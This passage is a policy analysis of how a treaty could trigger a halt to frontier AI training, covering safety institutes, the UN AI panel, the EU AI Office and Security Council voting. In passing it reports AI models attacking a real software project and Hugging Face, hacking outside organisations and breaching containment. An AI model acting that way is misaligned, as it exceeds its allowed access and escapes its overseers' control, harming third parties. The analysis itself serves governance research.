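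If the institutes then determine from the results that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether through loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, the member states must ensure that its development pauses. The institutes would make both the finding and the decision, and governments would enforce it. As drafted, the pause applies only to that model. For a general halt, the institutes would have to reach the same finding about every leading model, or the drafters would have to add a clause.

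The draft sets two different standards of proof. Institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but states have to act only when the institutes determine that it does. The draft does not make clear what happens if the institutes are unsure about a model.

Scholefield and colleagues describe model testing as an immature science, and they cite the UK institute's view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Few advanced models would get through if doubt were enough for a pause, but institutes that needed proof of danger might never stop one. The researchers whose work the paper reviews disagree about who should carry the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to show that it is safe, as companies do in other high-risk industries, though they accept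 that nobody can yet do this fully for AI.

### What "unacceptable" would mean

The treaty proposal doesn't define an unacceptable risk. It lets the institutes ask for a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer identifies the hazards and shows that the risk stays below a stated level. Supporters of the treaty have suggested elsewhere that a developer could continue if it showed that its model's risk of causing a loss of control was below 0.002 per cent a year, or 1 in 50,000. They describe this as the standard that society accepts for nuclear reactors.

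Scholefield and colleagues cite a different nuclear figure, the US regulator's goal that damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. That limit is five times as high as 1 in 50,000, and core damage need not kill anyone outside the plant. If loss of control could mean human extinction, the nuclear comparison would support a much lower number than either.

The suggested limit also applies to each model separately. If 50 models each ran at the limit and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 0.1 per cent a year and 1 per cent over a decade. States that want to cap the total risk would need a limit for the whole industry and a way to divide it among developers.

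Experience alone cannot confirm a risk this small. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* model-years without a disaster is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below 0.00002, an institute would need about 3/*p*, or 150,000, model-years without a single loss of control. Nuclear engineers have the same difficulty, so they calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts. They know from long use how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, and they work out how likely enough of them are to fail together to cause an accident. AI developers have no comparable failure rates. A capable model might also defeat several safeguards for the same reason, so an institute could not simply multiply together each safeguard's probability of failing.

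*‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, at a New York City hearing in October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not quantify the worst-case risk. Some experts think a numerical target is still worth having. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of discussions around the AI Action Summit, records the argument that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. A target can guide research before anyone can measure the risk, but an official who must decide whether to stop training needs evidence that is already available.

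The institutes would therefore use the figure of 0.002 per cent to judge how cautious to be, but would still make the decision themselves. Righetti makes the more practical suggestion that testers start from the evidence that would persuade policymakers and the public to accept a pause, such as a controlled trial showing that a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon, and work backwards to tests they can run. States could agree on such results in advance. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, 27 nations promised to work together on thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

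### The institutes and their network

Several institutes already cooperate in an international network. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) names the UK, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office among the founders. The list does not include China, which had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote in early 2025, although five Chinese organisations did similar work between them. The treaty needs both the United States and China, so the network would have to admit a Chinese body before it could take the decision.

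The institutes are technically the best qualified to declare an emergency. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the UK's institute was the only public body that had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview directly when European regulators were still asking about access. The institutes also don't sell models, but they belong to governments, which may want their own companies to stay ahead.

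An institute may get the access and security clearance needed for the deepest tests only for models developed in its own country, so Scholefield and colleagues expect the institutes to have to accept each other's results. In practice the American institute would then decide most questions about American models. Aviation regulators also rely on one another's approvals. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after a second one crashed, and the EU did so on 12 March. The US regulator, which had originally approved the American-built aircraft, waited until 13 March. Foreign regulators could act first because they control their own airspace, but a foreign institute cannot stop a training run in California.

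The proposal gives no rule for disagreements between institutes. An institute may also have to investigate an event it played a part in, as the UK's did after Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests.

The power to declare an emergency could go to a US-led body. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reported in July that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each published a plan that included such a body and independent testing, though they disagreed about the US government's role. A US-led body could probably get access to American models quickly, but China would have little reason to stop its own training when that body declared an emergency.

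### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes closer to representing all states. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. It publishes an annual report and shorter briefs on new issues. Its secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

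On 21 September 2026, the panel showed that it could examine a specific event by publishing its first brief, on the attack on Hugging Face that July. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) reports that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

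A finding of this kind could serve as the second step of activation. The panel could not take the third step, because its mandate requires its reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The mandate also excludes military AI, which a halt would have to cover. The panel took about two months to produce the brief, which is quick for a scientific assessment but slow for an emergency. The General Assembly could widen the mandate, but some governments that accepted an advisory panel might then want more control over who sits on it.

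### The EU's AI Office

Of the existing candidates, only the European Commission's AI Office can already use legal powers against developers in many countries. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The strictest of these apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU.

The EU AI Act combines a compute threshold with official judgement. The European Commission presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP (*Article 51*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will (Hannes Snellman, *Art. 52 AI Act*). The developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal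 Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, so officials can correct errors in both directions. The Commission can also change the threshold itself as technology develops.

The Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of 60 independent experts. Under *Article 90*, the panel may issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. It must set out the facts and its reasons. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, an alert needs the votes of a simple majority of the panel's members. That is at least 31 experts if all 60 seats are filled.

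After an alert, the Commission may investigate but does not have to. It first informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit. Under Article 92, the AI Office can then evaluate the model, with outside experts if necessary, and the Commission can demand access to it, including its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined.

At the end of this process, *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The legal term is "request", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

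None of the listed measures is an order to stop training. A lawyer could argue that a pause is one way to reduce a risk, but it is uncertain whether the Act applies to a model that has not been released. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised that doubt in October, when the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. A developer could also leave the European market and keep training elsewhere.

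The procedure has had little time to be tested. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission first acted on 26 August, when it sent questions to more than 30 companies (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The expert panel, appointed in June, held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. It then contributed to further questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment and what the companies had changed since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November, describes this work without mentioning a qualified alert. Four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the process was still at the fact-collecting stage.

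### What the official would need

An official who could stop training would have to see models before their release. In the spring of 2026 the EU depended on developers to offer access. OpenAI volunteered its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement when The Decoder reported on them. Anthropic did offer the EU's cybersecurity agency access, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Since August the Commission has been able to require access, but it also needs testers, and only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff were working on AI safety. An international official would depend on the states where the developers are based for access, and those states could refuse it on national security grounds. A treaty could discourage this by letting the official treat a refusal as grounds for a finding.

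The official's job would also have to be secure. In April 2002 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons dismissed its Director-General, José Bustani, in the middle of his term after a campaign by the United States, which accused him of mismanagement. He said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq under inspection. An international tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful, but he did not get the post back. The members of the European Central Bank's Executive Board have much better protection. They serve a single eight-year term, so they don't have to seek reappointment, and only the EU's Court of Justice can remove them. The experts on the EU's AI panel serve for 24 months and can be reappointed. Those terms are normal for advisers but would give too little protection to someone whose decision could make a powerful state lose its lead.

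Secure terms don't protect a body if states refuse to fill its seats. The United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few members to hear cases. An AI treaty could guard against this by letting the official who can declare an emergency stay in office until a successor takes over.

Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid because the people who understand frontier training have mostly worked for developers, taken their funding or relied on them for access to models. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page reports that most of the panel's 60 experts work in academia, and publishes their declarations of interest. The members include Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, and Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which tests developers' models. Excluding everyone with such a background would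 leave few people able to question a developer's account of its own model. A treaty could instead bar serving advisers from taking developers' pay or holding their shares, require them to step aside in cases about a former employer, and make them wait before taking a job in the industry.

An expert's existing views can be a source of bias, as money can. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU panel, and called for the licensing of frontier AI at the UN Security Council in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). A developer facing a halt might complain that Bengio had already made up his mind. A view reached through research is different from a financial interest, and an expert panel without firm views would be of little use. But when the same few people advise several bodies, agreement between those bodies is weaker evidence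 than it looks.

The rule that an alert must give reasons is worth copying. WHO's committees often left unclear which criteria an outbreak had met, and a developer ordered to stop would be entitled to know why. Publishing all the evidence could reveal trade secrets or show attackers how to repeat an incident. The official could therefore publish which criteria the evidence met, and give the evidence only to member states and reviewers.

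Someone would also have to be able to review the decision quickly. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, but the decisions stay in force unless the court suspends them. No such court could review an international official's decisions unless the treaty created one. A small standing panel of judges and technical experts could check within a few weeks whether the official had followed the procedure and had evidence for each criterion. The halt would have to stay in force during the review, or developers would appeal to keep training.

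### How far states have been willing to go

States have hesitated to delegate even the power to call a meeting. In March 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene an "Emergency Platform" in a complex global shock, meaning a crisis that affects many countries and several parts of life at once. His examples ranged from pandemics to large-scale disruption in cyberspace. The platform would have temporarily brought governments, UN agencies and companies together and collected their promises of help, but it would have had no power to give orders.

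In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, member states agreed that the UN should respond better to global shocks. They asked the Secretary-General to consider how, within existing authorities and in consultation with governments, but they did not give him standing authority. Some had worried about their sovereignty and about overlap with existing UN bodies.

On AI, the Pact led to advice and discussion. One of its annexes, the Global Digital Compact, promised the scientific panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the General Assembly set up both in 2025.

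The idea of a convening power came up again in September 2026, when a group of leaders asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted signatories from 21 countries and the European Commission. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement, so a missing signature does not always mean opposition. Still, the United States and China, whose developers matter most, had not endorsed even a threshold for convening states.

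Guterres had asked for authority over almost any kind of crisis, so the fate of the Emergency Platform does not settle whether governments would delegate the power to declare an AI emergency. They may find it easier to delegate a narrow power whose use they can foresee.

### Would states delegate a decision this expensive?

Unlike WHO's advice, a binding halt would leave data centres idle and might make a country lose its lead in a technology it considers vital to its security. Governments that have refused to let an official convene a meeting seem unlikely to let one impose such a halt. The official might also be afraid to act, because a halt would have far greater side effects than those that made WHO's committees hesitate.

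Governments do, however, let officials make some very expensive decisions. Aviation regulators grounded the 737 MAX without a vote of any parliament, and the grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion. Those were national officials acting under national law, so the comparison with an international AI halt is weaker. In an international case, the International Energy Agency's plan of January 1991, members could let the Executive Director decide when to activate the plan because they already knew the most that her decision could cost them.

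The best reply to the objection is to limit the disruption from an AI halt in the same way. States could let the official order a halt of, say, six weeks, with the duties written out in advance, and reserve the decision on any longer halt for themselves. Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least that long, so one leading developer considers such a halt bearable. But Anthropic chose when to delay, and an order that arrived in the middle of a training run would be more disruptive.

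A government might prefer letting an official call the halt to putting it to a vote. If it fears that rivals would use the negotiations to get ahead, an official who can stop everyone on the same day offers some protection. Politicians could also share the blame for an unpopular decision.

A power of this size would start a halt before governments had finished arguing about it. It would not be enough for a danger that takes a year to resolve, because the decision would return to governments after the six weeks.

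## Activation by political vote: the UN Security Council

Some governments will refuse to leave a decision this serious to a formula or an official, and will want to vote on it when the danger appears. The UN Security Council has the longest record of activating binding duties by vote. Its fifteen members can impose duties on all 193 UN member states, and can do so within hours when they agree.

Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter sets out the procedure. Under Article 39, the Council "shall determine" whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of it or an act of aggression. Once the Council finds that one of these exists, it can take two kinds of measures. Article 41 allows measures without armed force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations. Article 42 allows military action if the Council considers the milder measures inadequate. Under Article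 25, every member state has agreed to carry out the Council's decisions.

The finding also removes a state's legal protection against UN intervention in its domestic affairs. Article 2 of the Charter normally bars such intervention but makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII.

After a finding, the Council may order action, but it can also just make a recommendation, which states may ignore, or call for provisional measures under Article 40, such as a ceasefire. UN members have promised to carry out decisions that the Council will write only after a crisis has begun, whereas members of the International Energy Agency knew from the treaty text how much oil they would have to save at each threshold.

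### Nine votes and no veto

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, non-procedural decisions need nine votes in favour, with no permanent member opposed. The five permanent members are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms. The Charter requires the permanent members' "concurring votes", but the Council has long treated an abstention as compatible with that, so only a vote against counts as a veto. Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but no member can veto them.

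A resolution can therefore fail because of a veto or because too few members vote for it, and both happened on 30 October 2026. Russia vetoed an American draft that would have supported Morocco's claim to Western Sahara and ended the UN's peacekeeping mission there. The Council then voted on a Russian draft to keep the mission for another year, which received three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions, so the United States did not need its veto (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). The mission's mandate ran out the next day.

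Any seven members can block a resolution by withholding their votes, but a single permanent member can do it alone. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure such differences in 1954. Imagine that members join the supporters of a resolution one at a time, in random order. The pivotal member is the one whose support makes the resolution pass, and a member's power is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. An elected member is pivotal only when it comes ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members. There are 84 ways to choose those three, so the share is

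84 × 8! × 6! / 15!,

or 0.19 per cent. The ten elected members together have 1.9 per cent of the voting power, and each permanent member has 19.6 per cent. The calculation leaves out abstentions and assumes that all orders are equally likely, so it says little about how countries actually bargain. But it shows how little an elected member can achieve without the permanent five.

A party to a dispute, even a permanent member, must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully under Chapter VI. This exception to the veto doesn't cover Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto a Chapter VII finding about its own conduct.

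### What counts as a threat

The Charter doesn't define "threat to the peace". The National (2026) describes the omission as a deliberate source of flexibility that now causes strain, because any of five governments can veto a finding. The drafters of 1945 mainly had invasions in mind, but the Council later applied the term to civil wars, terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons.

In 1993 the Council used Chapter VII to create a tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The first person tried there, Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had no power to set up a court. The appeals judges rejected his argument in ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995), but they also rejected the idea that the Council is above the law.

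The judges reasoned that the Council is limited by the treaty that created it, and that Article 24 requires it to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles. They thought an "act of aggression" was easier to test legally than a "threat to the peace", which they called "more of a political concept". Even so, they held that the Council's discretion to find a threat was not "totally unfettered".

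The judges did not work out where the limit lies. They did not face the hard case, in which the Council declares a threat that most lawyers cannot see. A war had been going on in Yugoslavia long before the Council acted, and the Council had for decades treated internal wars, such as those in the Congo, Liberia and Somalia, as threats to the peace. Tadić himself no longer disputed that there was a threat.

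The judges also accepted that they could examine the Council's resolution only because their own jurisdiction depended on it, and that the Council's wide discretion left them little to review. One of them, Li Haopei, thought even this went too far. He wrote in a separate ICTY opinion that a tribunal's power to judge its own competence did not extend to the resolution that created it. The International Court of Justice had stated in 1971 that it had no general power to review decisions of UN bodies. A state that believes the Council has invented a threat therefore has no court to which it can appeal directly.

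### How quickly the Council has acted

Article 28 of the UN Charter requires every Council member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times so that the Council can meet at any hour, and the Council's delays have had causes other than difficulty in convening.

| Crisis | Council's response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion of South Korea, June 1950 | Found a breach of the peace | About a day |
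| Invasion of Kuwait, August 1990 | Found a breach of the peace and demanded withdrawal | Less than a day |
| Repression in Libya, from mid-February 2011 | Imposed sanctions on 26 February | About 11 days |
| Genocide in Rwanda, from 7 April 1994 | Imposed an arms embargo and authorised more troops on 17 May | 40 days |
| Repression and war in Syria, from mid-March 2011 | Ordered the destruction of chemical weapons on 27 September 2013 | About 30 months |

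North Korea attacked on the afternoon of 24 June 1950, New York time. The Council met at 2 p.m. the next day, according to New World Encyclopedia's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 82*. It adopted *Resolution 82 (1950)* by nine votes to none, with Yugoslavia abstaining, finding a breach of the peace and calling on North Korea to withdraw. Two days later it recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the attack. This second resolution received seven votes, the minimum needed in what was then an eleven-member Council.

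The Soviet Union, North Korea's main backer, was absent for both votes. It had boycotted the Council since January because the government in Taiwan held China's seat. After Soviet diplomats returned in August, the Council could do little more about the war. Korea is therefore weak evidence that the Council can act quickly when a permanent member objects, because the member that would have objected was absent.

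The Council's response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait is better evidence. The US ambassador, Thomas Pickering, told members that Iraqi troops had crossed the border at about 6.30 p.m. New York time on 1 August 1990. The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record* (1990) gives the meeting's scheduled start as 4.45 a.m. the next morning, about ten hours later. Fourteen members voted for *Resolution 660 (1990)*, none voted against, and Yemen did not take part. The Soviet Union voted in favour although Iraq had long been its ally. The invasion was plain for anyone to see, and the Cold War was ending.

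The Council imposed trade sanctions on 6 August, four days after finding that Iraq had broken the peace, and authorised force only on 29 November. Members found it much easier to agree on the finding than on going to war.

In Rwanda no permanent member cast a veto. On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the UN force there, cabled New York with an informant's warning of hidden weapons and plans for mass killing. The genocide began on 7 April. Two weeks later the Council cut the force from about 2,500 soldiers to 270. On 17 May it authorised 5,500, but governments were slow to provide them, and most arrived after the killing had ended in July. About 800,000 people died. Ingvar Carlsson, who led an independent inquiry, told a press conference that it would "always be difficult to explain" the timing of those two decisions (United Nations, 1999).

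The inquiry's report, which the United Nations also published, blamed a persistent lack of political will among member states. Eighteen American soldiers had died in Somalia six months earlier, and the US government did not want another mission to go wrong. An automatic trigger would have removed the need for a vote, but member states would still have had to send soldiers.

In Libya the Council imposed sanctions within two weeks and on 17 March 2011 authorised force to protect civilians. Russia and China abstained, but after NATO's air campaign helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, both complained that it had gone far beyond what the Council had approved. In October they vetoed a draft that condemned Syria's repression of protesters, and Russia went on to veto more than a dozen others on Syria. Sustainable Security's *Why Does UN Humanitarian Intervention Remain Selective?* (2017) uses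 Libya and Syria as its main example of uneven action. Governments that feel misled about one activation have a reason to block the next, but Libya cannot explain the whole difference, because Syria also had a stronger army and a closer alliance with Russia.

The Council did act on Syria once two of its permanent members, the United States and Russia, had reached a deal outside the Council. Rockets carrying nerve gas killed hundreds of people near Damascus on 21 August 2013. Washington and Moscow agreed in September that Syria would give up its chemical weapons, and the Council made this legally binding 37 days after the attack.

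The 2026 war with Iran allows a rare comparison of two institutions facing the same crisis. Eleven days after the war began on 28 February, the International Energy Agency's members agreed to release oil. On 7 April, China and Russia vetoed a Security Council draft resolution on keeping the Strait of Hormuz open, according to *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* (Gaston, 2026). An earlier resolution had condemned Iran's attacks in the region. The energy agency had an easier task because none of its members was being asked to give way to an opponent.

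### Epidemics as threats to the peace

The Council has also considered non-military dangers. On 18 September 2014 it unanimously adopted Resolution 2177. The United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response* (2014) reports that the resolution determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. The Global Observatory notes that a record 134 countries co-sponsored the resolution and that the Council had never before called a health issue a threat to the peace.

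That was 41 days after the WHO's declaration. The Council used the language of Article 39 but did not cite Chapter VII or impose sanctions. It called on states to send help and to lift travel restrictions on the affected countries. The finding was useful mainly for getting the attention of presidents and finance ministers, who can ignore a health agency more easily than the Security Council.

The Council adopted Resolution 2532 on COVID-19 on 1 July 2020, 153 days after the WHO declared an international health emergency. The main obstacle was a quarrel between the United States and China over whether the text should mention the WHO, which President Trump had accused of favouring China. The final version did not mention it. The resolution demanded a general ceasefire in the conflicts on the Council's agenda and a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days.

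The Council did not determine a threat under Article 39 this time. It considered the pandemic "likely to endanger" peace and security, a phrase from Chapter VI, under which the Council normally makes recommendations. The epidemic that received the stronger finding was concentrated in three West African countries, while the pandemic had reached nearly every state, so the scale of the danger cannot explain the difference. In 2014 the permanent members agreed on what to do and none of them was to blame for the outbreak, whereas by the summer of 2020 two of them were blaming each other.

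### What predicts action

Binder's *Paths to intervention* compares 31 humanitarian crises between 1991 and 2004. It scores each crisis on how fully it meets conditions such as severe human suffering, then looks for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany strong Council action. Severe suffering led to strong action only when combined with other conditions, such as effects on neighbouring countries, earlier involvement by international institutions and a target state too weak to resist.

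This fits the dated cases fairly well. Syria had widespread suffering and many refugees, but it also had a powerful protector. But thirty-one crises is a small sample for a search over several combinations, and the period covered ends before the disputes over Libya and Syria.

Before the Council can vote on a crisis, someone must put it on the agenda. *Selective Attention* (2022) describes the earlier evidence on how this happens as inconclusive. Some quantitative studies found that the Council responds to shared concerns such as attacks on civilians, while others gave more weight to the interests of its strongest members. The two explanations are compatible, since how soon a conflict reaches the agenda depends on the permanent members' interests, the number of civilian deaths, the wishes of the elected members and the extent of disagreement among Council members.

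### Evidence from interested governments

The Council has no intelligence service and relies heavily on information from governments, which usually want a particular result. On the morning after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Iraq's representative told the Council that the events were an internal Kuwaiti matter and that a "Free Provisional Government" had asked Iraq for help. The US ambassador, Thomas Pickering, replied that Iraq had the order of events wrong, since it had invaded first and staged the coup afterwards, and no Council member voted for Iraq's version.

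Thirteen years later, on 5 February 2003, a permanent member gave the Council doubtful evidence. The US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented intercepted conversations, satellite photographs and drawings of mobile laboratories as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. The claim about the laboratories rested mainly on an Iraqi defector in Germany, who later admitted that he had made it up. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles. Powell seems to have believed most of what he presented, so a government with a stake in the decision can mislead the Council without intending to lie.

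Many members remained unconvinced in 2003, partly because the UN had its own inspectors in Iraq. Their head, Hans Blix, told the Council on 14 February that movements at a munitions site, which Powell had presented as a clean-up, could just as easily have been routine. The United States, Britain and Spain wanted a resolution to clear the way for war but could not find the nine votes they needed, and France said it would veto one. The three sponsors withdrew the draft on 17 March. The voting rules had kept the Council from acting on a false alarm, but American and British forces still invaded within days.

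### Buying votes and trading vetoes

Governments can also reward or punish members for their votes. Yemen voted against the use of force in Iraq in November 1990, and the United States then cut off about $70 million in planned aid. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rises by 59 per cent on average while it holds an elected seat, and by more in years when the Council has important decisions to make. Because the elected seats rotate, a sudden rise in the country's needs is unlikely to explain the increase.

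A permanent member can use its veto to win concessions on a largely unrelated issue. In June 2002 the United States vetoed an extension of the UN police mission in Bosnia to shield its peacekeepers from the new International Criminal Court. Twelve days later the Council gave peacekeepers from countries outside the court a one-year exemption, and the mission continued. In January 1997 China vetoed sending military observers to support Guatemala's peace process because of Guatemala's ties with Taiwan. It allowed the deployment ten days later, after talks between the two governments.

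Veto counts leave out much of this bargaining because sponsors often weaken or drop a draft when a permanent member threatens to vote against it, as the sponsors of the Iraq resolution did. When a rule requires rivals to agree, each can demand concessions in return for its consent, and those demands tend to grow when the others are in a hurry.

### Consent and representation

The first argument for the Council's legitimacy is that nearly every state has consented to its authority. By joining the UN, states accept in Article 24 of the Charter that the Council acts on their behalf. No other institution with comparable powers has such wide consent. A state under sanctions may argue that the Council misjudged it, but can hardly claim that it never accepted the procedure.

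But that consent is old and very general. Most governments joined when Council action was rare, and they could not negotiate over what might count as a threat. The permanent members are the main victors of the Second World War. No country in Africa or Latin America has a permanent seat, and neither does India, the world's most populous country. The Charter still lists the "Republic of China" and the "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" among the five permanent members.

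UN members enlarged the Council from eleven to fifteen in 1965 by adding elected seats. They were still negotiating over "equitable representation" in 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Any change to the Charter needs ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent Council members, so each of the five can also block a reduction of its own power.

Defenders of the veto argue that it keeps the great powers in the UN. If the Council could order measures against one of them, that state might leave or fight, which would put the UN at war with a nuclear power. On this view, the veto stops the Council from making decisions it could not enforce. The argument is serious when the decision involves force, but it does not apply to vetoes cast over Taiwan's diplomatic relations or to protect an ally that has gassed its own citizens.

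A state with a stake in the decision can also sit on the Council. Rwanda held an elected seat in 1994, so the government whose soldiers and militias were carrying out the genocide could follow the Council's discussions. On 17 May it cast the only vote against the arms embargo.

### Ways round a veto

When the Soviet Union returned to the Council in August 1950, the United States looked for a way to keep the UN involved in Korea. That November, the General Assembly, where each state has one vote and none has a veto, adopted a resolution called Uniting for Peace. Under the resolution, the Assembly can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours if a veto stops the Council from acting on a threat to the peace. Either nine Council members or a majority of all UN members can call the session. The Council's vote is procedural, so a permanent member cannot block it.

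The Assembly can then recommend measures by a two-thirds majority, including the use of force after a breach of the peace. As Gaston explains, Uniting for Peace gives the Assembly no powers beyond those in the Charter, and the Assembly's recommendations aren't binding. Article 11 requires it to refer matters that need "action" to the Council. The International Court of Justice held in 1962 that this reserves coercive measures to the Council, but that the Assembly may take other measures, such as setting up peacekeeping missions if the host country agrees.

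The procedure worked well in the Suez crisis of 1956. Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, and Britain and France vetoed Council action. The Assembly called for a ceasefire on 2 November, four days after the fighting began, and created a UN force within another three days. The attackers stopped, although American pressure on the British currency probably counted for more than the vote. The Assembly also told the Soviet Union to withdraw from Hungary that week, but the Soviet Union faced no such pressure and crushed the uprising.

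Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Six days after the invasion began, the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw. Russia did not withdraw, and the Assembly was still calling for a ceasefire on the fourth anniversary, in February 2026. Assembly votes show how isolated a country is and can encourage other states to impose their own sanctions, but they cannot oblige anyone to act. An agreement that needed binding duties in every country could not rely on this route.

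A newer measure is meant to make vetoes more embarrassing. Under the UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022), or Resolution 76/262, the Assembly meets within ten working days of every veto to debate the situation, unless an emergency session is already dealing with it. No government has to request the meeting, so this is a small automatic trigger attached to a political vote. The debate goes ahead whichever state cast the veto. On 1 October 2026, the Assembly debated a veto by China and Russia over a panel of experts on Iran sanctions (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)).

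Permanent members vetoed 20 proposals between April 2022 and August 2026, according to the United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2026). Russia vetoed 12 of them, four together with China, and the United States vetoed the other eight. Britain and France vetoed none. The General Assembly debated 14 of the vetoes under the new rule and took up the other six in emergency sessions.

None of the 14 debates led to a resolution. After the Hormuz veto, many governments spoke of a missed opportunity, and the Assembly's president invited them to propose texts of their own, but none was adopted. Gaston suggests that the Assembly, as well as the Council, may have missed an opportunity, since it had often called for ceasefires and appointed mediators in the past. Resolution 76/262 guarantees that governments will meet, but they still need a two-thirds majority to act.

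## What a vote by governments on an AI halt would require

A treaty that lets governments start a halt by vote has to say who votes and how many must agree. The halt also needs the consent of any state that could keep training AI despite the vote, whether or not the treaty gives that state a veto.

### Whose refusal would defeat a halt

A state has a practical veto if it can train frontier models on its own territory and the others are unable or unwilling to do what it would take to make it stop. The United States and China clearly qualify. Since 2022, 72 per cent of new AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and production data.

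If the United States refused to stop, most of the world's frontier training would continue. China's veto is less obvious because China has much less capacity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* put the site at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips in November 2026, and projects 141,000 by early 2028.

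That is still enough to break a halt. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at a precision common in training. If Horinger achieved 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take

10²⁶ / (81,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 3.1 × 10⁶ seconds,

or 36 days. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban any run larger than a hundredth of that size. The calculation is generous to Huawei, since it assumes that the whole site works on one run and that its chips work together as well as Nvidia's. Colossus 2 could finish the same run in under three days. But China would not need to match American capacity to defeat a halt, because American data centres would be standing idle.

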